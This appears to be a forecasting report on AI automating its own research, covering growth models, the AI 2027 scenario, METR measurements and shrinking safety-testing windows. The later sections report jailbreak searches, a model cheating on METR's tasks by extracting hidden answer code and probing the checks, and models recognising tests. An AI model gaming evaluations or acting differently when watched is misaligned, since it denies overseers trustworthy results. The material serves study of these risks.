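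So far the change looks gradual, since METR estimates that Anthropic's pace had already doubled while people still directed the research. Epoch AI's formula also suggests that a 100-day run is too long. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, the longest worthwhile run would be about six weeks, which makes the 30-day column more realistic. However, runs in Epoch AI's data were still getting longer, and a lab using six-month runs by the time of full automation would face a more than threefold delay.

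Some of the delay in the simulation comes from sharing chips between training and research. When training uses half of the chips, research on algorithms starts at half speed. This may be why even a 30-day training run doubles the total time.

The simulation also assumes more favorable conditions than retraining from scratch, because it never discards a model. Every day of training adds to what the AI has already learned. If the lab had to start each model from nothing, it would get no benefit until the new run had overtaken the old one, so the first gains would come later. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil built a version that starts each model from nothing, but doesn't report its results.

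### How short a run can get

Both of Davidson's models let the length of training runs shrink towards zero. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this assumption largely determines how explosive the result is. He calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time. For capability to become infinite by some date, as it does in the simulation, the lab must complete infinitely many generations before that date.

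Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time falls quickly enough. If successive generations take 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 days and keep halving, all of them together take 200 days. If generation n instead takes 100/n days (100, 50, 33, 25 and so on), the first ten take 293 days and the first hundred take 519. This total grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite, no matter how much each generation adds.

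Ord thinks it very unlikely that labs can bring the generation time close to zero. Training a better model and putting it to work takes some minimum time. Once the generation time reaches that minimum, the kind of growth in Davidson's simulation ends. If each generation then improves capability by the same percentage, progress continues at a fast but constant rate. It can still accelerate if each generation brings a larger percentage gain than the one before.

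This weakens Davidson's conclusion less than it may seem to, because nobody expects infinite capability and the dangers don't depend on it. Ord points out that a lab working at ten times the human pace would make a decade of progress every year, even without speeding up further. But his argument makes the simulation's estimates in months less reliable, because they measure the time to a point that a lab with a minimum run length would never reach.

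Davidson suggests that governments could require frontier labs to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning. The reported times would also show whether labs are shortening their runs as research speeds up, as his 20% figure assumes.

### Improving a model without retraining it

A lab can avoid long training runs by training an existing base model further, giving the model better tools and prompts, or reducing the compute it needs so more copies can run on the same chips. Davidson left these methods out of his analysis and says they could allow a very fast intelligence explosion without any retraining from scratch.

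Eth and Davidson cite an analysis which found that a single improvement of this kind often raises performance in a particular area as much as five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as 100 times would. If GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 share a base model, OpenAI's refinements between them, described earlier, are a recent example.

It's unclear how long a lab can keep improving its models without training a new base model. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon. An agent can rewrite its own tools in seconds, but the underlying model stays the same, so there is little left to gain after a few rounds. OpenAI did eventually train a new base model for GPT-5.5.

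The answer also depends on what kind of progress matters most. Davidson treats a model with twice the effective training compute as twice as productive, so a better model is worth the same as more copies of the old one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that models which measure all progress on one such scale imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do.

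Labs can often improve efficiency without training a new base model. But if they need new base models to extend the range of tasks AI can do, and the tasks it can't yet do hold back the rest of the research, long training runs would matter more than they do in Davidson's model.

### Fixed chips and large experiments

Davidson holds the number of chips constant because a software intelligence explosion, by definition, doesn't need more of them. Real labs keep buying chips, which would let them shorten their runs without giving up capability. They can also move chips between uses. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. Suppose a lab uses 20% of its chips for a final run and 80% for experiments. It could roughly halve the run's length by moving a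 quarter of the experimental chips to it, but it would have a quarter less capacity to test new ideas.

The assumption causes a more serious problem for the growth model. Researchers estimated the model's parameters from a period when computing power was growing fast. Some algorithms are much more useful at large scale, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which improves large training runs much more than small ones. With a fixed number of chips, labs might find fewer such improvements.

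The effect could be large enough to prevent an explosion. Economists summarise the growth model with *r*, the ratio of λ to β, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, and the 90% intervals for two of them extend below 1. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that algorithms would improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve *r*, to between 0.6 and 0.95, and each doubling of software would then take longer than the last. Eth and Davidson had already lowered their range for *r* from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to allow for constant hardware. This uncertainty matters much more than retraining, which delays the acceleration but can't turn it into a slowdown.

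Experiments could cause a similar problem if researchers have to test new ideas near full scale. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given test, but labs would also use them to train stronger models, so the tests would have to grow to match. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if the compute needed for experiments has to keep pace with frontier training runs.

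Nobody knows whether small experiments can replace large ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI systems doing the research could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. But predicting how one design will perform at a larger scale is easier than predicting whether a new design will work at that scale.

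### Training data

Faster training doesn't help if the lab lacks suitable data. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. Forethought accepts that a shortage of data could delay when AI takes over AI research. There is plenty of code to learn from, but much less material that demonstrates good judgment about what to study. Once an intelligence explosion has started, however, Forethought thinks a data shortage would slow it but not stop it.

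A shortage of data matters less than one might expect because better software lets a lab reach the same capability with less data and compute. Researchers can also reuse the same data in many experiments.

Data quality is a harder problem. Labs now improve their data by filtering out poor text, paying experts for demonstrations and building training tasks out of real software. These methods all rely on what people already know or have made. Once AI is better than the best experts, it has to produce better examples itself, which takes a lot of computing power. Reinforcement learning shows that this is possible, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

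New methods create another problem, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models can work well with the transformer because their training data includes millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. A few papers written by AI wouldn't be enough, because models need far more examples than people do to learn something new. AI could therefore match people at research with today's methods, then fall behind them again with methods it has just invented. It could write its own training material, but that would take time and chips.

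Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. It argues that they slow every step by about the same proportion, so each step still takes less time than the one before. For example, if steps of 10, 8 and 6.4 months each take 50% longer, they become 15, 12 and 9.6 months.

The argument fails if the problems get worse as AI improves. If the second step took 30% longer than it otherwise would and the third took 69% longer, the same three steps would take 10, 10.4 and 10.8 months, and progress would no longer accelerate. Forethought gives no data to rule this out, and its best evidence that the effect is small is indirect. In many areas, labs already use data close to the level of the best human experts. If software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, which Forethought considers plausible but doesn't demonstrate, moving beyond that level may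 not be much harder.

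## The chain of successors forecast in "AI 2027" and its revision in 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which a lab's models take over its research and produce superintelligence by the end of 2027. It follows a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, through a chain of five models, each of which helps build the next. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. When they published the scenario in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for these events, but their median dates were somewhat later.

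| Model | Date | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Research ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | late 2025 | 1.5× in early 2026, later 2× | codes well under close management |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3× | nearly matches the best research engineers |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4×, then 10× in June and 25× in August | codes better than any person |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50× | does AI research better than any person |
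| Agent-5 | November 2027 | about 250× | vastly better than any human researcher |

The last speed-up comes from a supplement to the scenario, which gives it for the level of ability that OpenBrain reaches that month.

A speed-up of 3 means that the lab makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI, including the time spent waiting for experiments. The scenario attributes half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithms makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

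The gaps between the five models are about 13, 2, 6 and 2 months, so they don't shrink steadily. The models' names mark points in nearly continuous training. Agent-2 gets new weights every day, and Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3. In June 2027, OpenBrain chooses further reinforcement learning over new giant training runs. The scenario therefore mostly avoids the retraining delays that Davidson modelled, which is a bold assumption for a year of so much progress.

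### Decades of human work in a few months

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the argument for such rapid progress. For each step between two levels of ability, it estimates how long people would need without help from AI and with a fixed stock of chips. It then divides that time by the speed-up from AI, which rises during the step.

| Step | Time people would need | AI speed-up | Gap between median dates | Gap in the scenario |
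|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5× to 25× | 4 months | 5 months |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25× to 250× | 4 months | 3 months |
| To superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250× to 2,000× | 5 months | 1 month |

(They also gave a 15% chance that the first step takes no time, because the first superhuman coder turns out to be a superhuman researcher as well.)

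In the median forecast, the gaps don't shrink. Each step contains about five times as much human work as the one before, which cancels most of the growth in speed-up. The last step shrinks to a month only in the scenario.

The forecast is very uncertain. Its 80% interval for how long the last step would take humans runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, even though the forecast assumes that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

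The first speed-up in "AI 2027", a factor of 5, is the easiest to check. "AI 2027" defines a superhuman coder as a system that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per researcher using 5% of its compute. The forecast's guess is that this would make the coding part of research about 100 times as fast. But researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss results and decide what to try next, so research as a whole would become only about five times as fast.

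### The arithmetic of a shrinking chain

If the first model takes a time *T* to build and each later one takes a fraction *q* of the time before it, the whole chain takes

T + qT + q²T + … = T/(1 − q)

If *T* is six months, that is 12 months for *q* = 0.5 and 20 months for *q* = 0.7. But, as Ord argued, the time per model can't shrink to zero. The next table uses a minimum of one month for training and testing.

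| | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | No shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time with no minimum | 12 months | 20 months | unlimited |
| When one-month cycles begin | after 10.5 months | after 17.6 months | never |
| Models finished in 12 months | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Models finished in 24 months | 16 | 12 | 4 |

If there is a minimum time between models, the chain has no end date. With a one-month minimum, the lab eventually builds one new model a month. If each model improves on the last by as much as the first one did, progress is then six times as fast as at the start. A two-month minimum would limit the speedup to three times, and a legal waiting period could have the same effect.

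Progress can go faster than that only if each model brings a bigger improvement. If Agent-4 makes algorithmic progress 50 times faster, a lab that builds one model a month has to fit about four years of ordinary progress into each model.

The table also shows that counting models early on is little help in judging whether a lab is speeding up. After a year, a lab with *q* at 0.7 has finished the same number of models as a lab that isn't speeding up.

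### The scenario against the record

For most of 2026, the AI 2027 scenario looked too fast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the quantities they could measure were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of falling within 2027.

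Individual measures differed widely from those averages. By the spring, according to an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, measured uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then, while the leading labs' revenue had exceeded its forecast. Uplift matters far more than revenue for the chain of successors, because without it no model helps build the next one.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic reversed this picture. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which they place five months ahead of the scenario. (Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale also gives 2^0.8, or 1.7. The 1.8 mentioned earlier takes 80% of the added speed.)

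A simpler comparison gives a smaller lead. If algorithms make up half of progress, they must improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. The 2.4 figure falls between the multipliers for late Agent-1 and Agent-2. Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 in the scenario, so Anthropic was at most three months ahead in October 2026.

METR's range is too wide to show whether Anthropic was keeping pace with the scenario. By the same calculation, a total acceleration of 1.3 would put the company level with Agent-1 in early 2026, more than half a year behind the scenario, while an acceleration of 3 would put it close to Agent-3.

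### How the forecast moved

The forecasters changed their dates several times before November. In July 2025 they pushed their median date for a superhuman coder 1.5 years later. That December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier model had, largely because it assumed AI would help less before then. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

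The November change was much larger. The group's main milestone is now the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. In November, all the authors expected it in 2027 unless labs or governments deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

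They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7× speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgment, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growing uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
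| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

These methods mostly depend on data about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If METR overestimated Anthropic's acceleration, or if staff overestimated their own uplift, several of the dates would shift in the same direction.

I would give the February date the least weight. In August, even the most aggressive version of the full model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Keeping only the runs that match that speed-up means relying on the model's most extreme cases. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the model gave later dates. They haven't settled on why the model was wrong.

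In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He points out that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can move the date a lot.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra expects better models to speed up researchers more, so that each improvement takes less time than the last. If this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

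The shrinking chain shows how such a date can come about. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and its pace doubles again each time the lab completes what was once a year of progress. The first such year takes six months, the next three, and so on, for a total of 12 months. If the pace doubles only after every two such years of progress, the total is 24 months. If ideas become harder to find as quickly as AI gets better at finding them, the pace doesn't rise at all.

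Nobody has measured which of these is closest. METR compared the pace before October 2025 with the pace after it, which gives only one change of pace, and estimating *q* requires at least two.

Cotra herself calls the extrapolation naive, and both her tenfold uplift and METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration are very uncertain. Her account of diminishing returns is also a reason to doubt that the gains would compound easily.

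### The size of an explosion

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how much progress would follow once AI can do all of a lab's research, whereas most forecasts give a date for some milestone. They started with AI that can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They held computing power constant and ran many simulations with different assumptions.

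| Total AI progress, at recent rates | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of AI progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, or between GPT-3.5 and o3. Software normally provides only half of that progress, so fitting three years of total progress into one year takes six years' worth of software progress.

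The results depend on three uncertain quantities. The first is the initial speed-up of software progress, estimated at between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. The second is *r*, the return to research effort, estimated at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, with a guess of 6 to 16 factors of ten.

In their model, each doubling of software takes

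2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where a lower *p* means that researchers working in parallel duplicate more of each other's work. This is the *q* of the shrinking chain, applied to doublings of software instead of new models. For example, with *p* at 0.5 and *r* at 1.2, *q* is 0.94, so each doubling takes only 6% less time than the last. With *r* at 2, *q* falls to 0.84, and with *r* at 0.8 it rises to 1.09 and progress slows down. As software gets closer to its limit, *r* falls, so even a strong explosion eventually fades.

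Much of the progress in this model therefore comes from the initial jump in speed, not from compounding. A lab that starts at eight times the normal software pace can make several years of progress in one year, even if each doubling takes almost as long as the last.

Davidson and Houlden calculate that *AI 2027* fits about six years of progress into eight months and ten years into 13 months. They put the chance of a faster intelligence explosion at about 20%, and conclude that 30 years of progress in one year would require a major paradigm shift.

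In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner than he did before. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate without more chips, and he is less bullish than the AI Futures Project. Anthropic's results suggest that better models add more research labour than he had thought. They count against the view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute, but not against the more moderate view that limited compute caps progress at several times today's pace.

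### What forecasters expected in 2025

Before the evidence from Anthropic, respondents to METR's August 2025 pilot survey thought rapid acceleration was unlikely. Eight experts in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in effective compute before 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

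The superforecasters and experts also said what would change their minds. If AI outperformed people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median forecast would rise to 18%, while the experts' would stay almost the same, at 20.5%. Both groups thought that good results on day-long research tasks would reveal little, since many expected AI to master that test by 2027. If an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts would consider threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

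Anthropic's doubling doesn't settle the survey's question because it concerns one company, a shorter period and a later baseline. The faster pace also has to hold on average for two full years before 2029, so the last period that could count is 2027 and 2028. The survey had 18 participants, who sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so its medians are only a rough guide to what informed people believed.

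### The case for slower progress

Even if AI has sped up Anthropic's research, the time between successor models may stop shrinking. The estimates in *Takeoff Forecast* allow for this. The top of its 80% interval for the step from a superhuman researcher to a superintelligent one is 380 years of human work, which would take at least a year and a half at a speed-up of 250 and about 15 years at a speed-up of 25. *AI 2027* also includes an example in which research becomes 100 times as fast but reaches hard limits within weeks.

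A shortage of compute for experiments could slow the chain sooner. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander replies for his team that smarter researchers can get more out of the same chips. Sceptics answer that researchers need chips to find out how to do that.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that extra chips explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. He supports this with Greenblatt's rule, under which doubling experiment compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast even if uplift stays the same.

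Tadepalli also tests high estimates of uplift by asking what a lab would give up to keep its AI. Let *K* be the uplift and *f* the share of experiment compute that the lab would sacrifice. The lab breaks even when

K^0.55 × (1 − f)^0.45 = 1

An uplift of 7 gives *f* = 91%, so Anthropic should prefer losing nine tenths of its experiment compute to losing its best models. By a similar calculation, it should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing those models. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either conclusion.

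OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median respondent would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%. This is the best evidence against an uplift near 10, because respondents had to say what they would give up instead of guessing a multiple. However, GPT-5.2 was already useful for coding, so the total uplift over working without AI must be higher. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher than 1.3.

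The third difficulty is that much research has no clear test of success. Nobody can check whether a research direction was worth pursuing as quickly as a computer can check whether code runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher is a scientific problem that better training tasks alone won't solve. They guessed that people would need about five years to solve it. If AI made research five times faster, solving it would still take a year, compared with five months in the scenario.

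The same difficulty could return after AI has automated its own research. Labs would need data and feedback from many other fields before their models could outperform experts in all of them. METR measured neither, so its report gives no reason to expect that last step to be quick, as Tadepalli points out. He finds this kind of bottleneck plausible but hasn't studied it in depth.

Competition between labs also provides some evidence that AI uplift is not yet the main cause of progress. If it were, the lab with the best internal models should be pulling away. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's better internal models help it stay three to nine months ahead of the other companies. Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind has nearly caught up in public models, although its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Google might still be well behind internally,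 so this evidence is suggestive at best.

### What to watch in 2027

By the summer, Anthropic's AECI scores could show whether progress is steady or compounding. The table shows how many points its best internal model would gain after October 2026. The last column uses the chain from the 12-month example above, in which the pace doubles after six months and again three months later.

| Months after October 2026 | Back to the old pace | Steady at the new pace | Compounding |
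|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 9 | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 10.5 | 14 | 25 | 43.5 |

In April 2027 the scores would show whether the faster pace had lasted, but not whether it was compounding. By July the scores expected under the two explanations would differ by about 7 points, nearly as much as the increase from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The test works only if Anthropic adds harder benchmarks and outsiders can see scores for internal models.

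The share of research that Claude leads is a second indicator. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly that the research will be nearly fully automated by the end of that year. If the share rises as predicted but AECI doesn't rise faster, experiments or a shortage of ideas are probably limiting progress. If AECI does rise faster while research compute stays on its previous trend, Tadepalli's explanation becomes much weaker.

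Labs could also repeat OpenAI's question every quarter and track what share of their colleagues researchers would give up for better AI. Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher as one that a company would choose over its entire human research staff. An answer of 40% is still far from that, but the share should be close to 100% by late 2027 if the November forecast is right.

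## Safety testing time from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5

If a lab builds successor models faster, testers have less time with each one before the next arrives. The lab can delay a model's release until the testers finish, or shorten the tests.

OpenAI gave safety evaluators six months with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. By April 2025 it was giving them only days with a new model, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which summarised a Financial Times report. One person testing the company's models at the time called this reckless. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) draws on the same report, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

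The known windows from 2026 are longer than that:

| Model | Testers | Time before general release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | safety evaluators | six months |
| New OpenAI models in early 2025 | safety evaluators | days, sometimes less than a week |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | four private red-teaming firms | 36 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |

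The rows cover different kinds of testing, so they don't form a clear trend. The four firms red-teamed GPT-5.6, meaning they attacked its safeguards, and had access from 3 June, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). METR mainly wanted to know how much the two Claude models could speed up AI research.

The time between releases has also shrunk. GPT-4's six months of testing took up less than a fifth of the 33 months since GPT-3's release. The firms had GPT-5.6 for 36 days, nearly half of the 77 days since GPT-5.5's release. Relative to the release interval, outside testing of GPT-5.6 was unusually long, and OpenAI could hardly have given the firms six months without skipping several releases.

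### Tests by the lab and by outsiders

A lab can test its own model throughout development, but outsiders must wait for the lab to give them access. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window in March 2026. Even an outside tester who started the same day as Anthropic's staff would have had only about six weeks before the company announced the model.

METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 mainly from information Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI research abilities (METR, 2026). It supplemented this with its own tests, run over the ten business days. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks and called the evaluation preliminary. It published its Opus 5.5 summary three weeks after its Mythos 5.1 summary. If its access ended before it published, it must have started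 on Opus 5.5 by 9 September, eight days after it finished with Mythos 5.1.

METR can't keep up with every release. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it explains that limited capacity delays some measurements and makes it skip some models altogether. The list of evaluation reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has nothing between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in late June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic made nine main releases in that time. (The list is incomplete, since it also leaves out the Mythos 5.1 report, and METR did measure some of the nine in other ways.)

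Outside testing has improved in that results now come out sooner. METR published its report on GPT-4o 86 days after the model's release and its report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet 132 days after. For GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5, it published on the day of release. But the labs keep some control over what outsiders publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6, and Anthropic could edit the summary on Opus 5.5. METR (2026) did not change its conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

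### Which tests can go faster

Labs can speed up automated searches for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, by using more chips. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search for jailbreaks that work on many different requests. With 10,000 such chips, that would take about three days. The best jailbreak it found let GPT-5.6 Sol complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure fell to zero.

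Human experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, still got past the same safeguards. They tested them in several rounds and found general jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks every time, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected to find more. The automated result of zero therefore applied only to one known attack. Each round also takes time because the lab has to fix the weakness before testers can attack the new version.

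The four private firms had tested earlier OpenAI models, so they already knew the company's rules and which attacks had worked. That saves time at the start of each release but doesn't remove the wait for fixes.

In another automated test, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used a classifier to count how many replies broke OpenAI's rules. When OpenAI tried this method on GPT-5.5, the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. That is accurate enough to catch a large change in common problems, but the method is much less useful for rare problems or for abilities that users of the previous model had no reason to ask for.

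Trials with people in a laboratory are much harder to speed up. OpenAI thinks hands-on lab skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a biological weapon. The direct test is to give novices a model and see how well they do lab work, which can't go faster than the experiments themselves. OpenAI instead used written tests, results from earlier lab studies and outside testing. It then treated all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in biology as a precaution, and said further lab studies might change this judgment. This avoids a long delay, but if the models turn out to be less dangerous, OpenAI will have restricted legitimate users unnecessarily.

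Running more copies at once only partly speeds up testing on long tasks for AI agents. If one run takes two days, testers can start a hundred copies together and have all the results in two days. But if they then find a flaw in the setup, they have to start over, and in two weeks they can do that only about six times. Shorter tasks reduce the delay. OpenAI used a reduced version of a benchmark in which an agent improves a small language model, and cut the time limit from ten hours to five. However, the shorter test can't show what the agent would have done with the other five hours.

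### When the tests become too easy

Testers also need time to write new tests, because models eventually do well on nearly every task in the old ones. The tasks behind METR's original time horizon mostly took people eight hours or less. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even an expanded set was nearly too easy. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this made Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon very imprecise, at about 12 hours with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

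GPT-5.6 Sol was harder still to measure because it cheated more often in METR's tests than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final checks would be. The estimate depends almost entirely on what one does with those runs:

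| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

The top of the middle interval is nearly six years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model wasn't far beyond existing ones. The conclusion is probably right, but the trend is weak support for it, because such a test should be able to detect a model that breaks the trend.

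OpenAI's models exceeded the company's warning level on three of four biology tests for novice-level risk, but two of those tests may be saturated, since GPT-5.6 scored lower on them than GPT-5.5. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have also saturated. It suggests that the company still rates that risk as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before.

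METR published updated measurements on 20 November, about nine months after it reported that the old tasks were running out. OpenAI and Anthropic made twelve main releases in between. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". The new tasks include open-ended ones and some that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

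METR had to estimate how long people would need for the longest tasks, because timing a person on a month-long task would take at least a month, however quickly a model can do it.

As part of the update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If this holds more widely, AI is speeding up model building much more than test building, and testing will take up a growing share of each cycle.

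### When models recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in normal use. This was METR's main disagreement when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage work. METR thought test recognition might have made the results of Anthropic's alignment tests less reliable. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, which suggested they might have missed more.

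Three groups looked for signs that GPT-5.6 Sol recognized when it was being tested. AISI found them in 3.2% of runs when it tested whether the model would sabotage safety research unprompted, and in 9% when it placed the model in the middle of sabotage already under way. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for an early version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI looked more broadly for any reasoning about how the model would be graded or monitored, and found slightly more of it than in GPT-5.5.

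Apollo's lower figure could mean that the model notices tests less often or that it mentions them less often, and Apollo can't tell which. Recognizing a test also doesn't always help the model. In one of Apollo's tests, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples.

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. But a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since training might have taught it to avoid detection. To rule this out, testers would need deep access to the lab's internal systems. A few more weeks with the finished model before release wouldn't be enough.

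Replaying real conversations avoids much of the problem. OpenAI found almost no reasoning about grading when it had GPT-5.6 Sol continue earlier ChatGPT conversations. Replaying coding agents' sessions convincingly is harder, because another model has to simulate the tools and files. When a judge compared a simulated coding session with the real one, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect simulation.

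### The holds on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government intervened in the release of both companies' best models. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with guardrails that blocked certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that researchers at Amazon then used the model to get information on how to carry out a cyberattack, which led to a government order.

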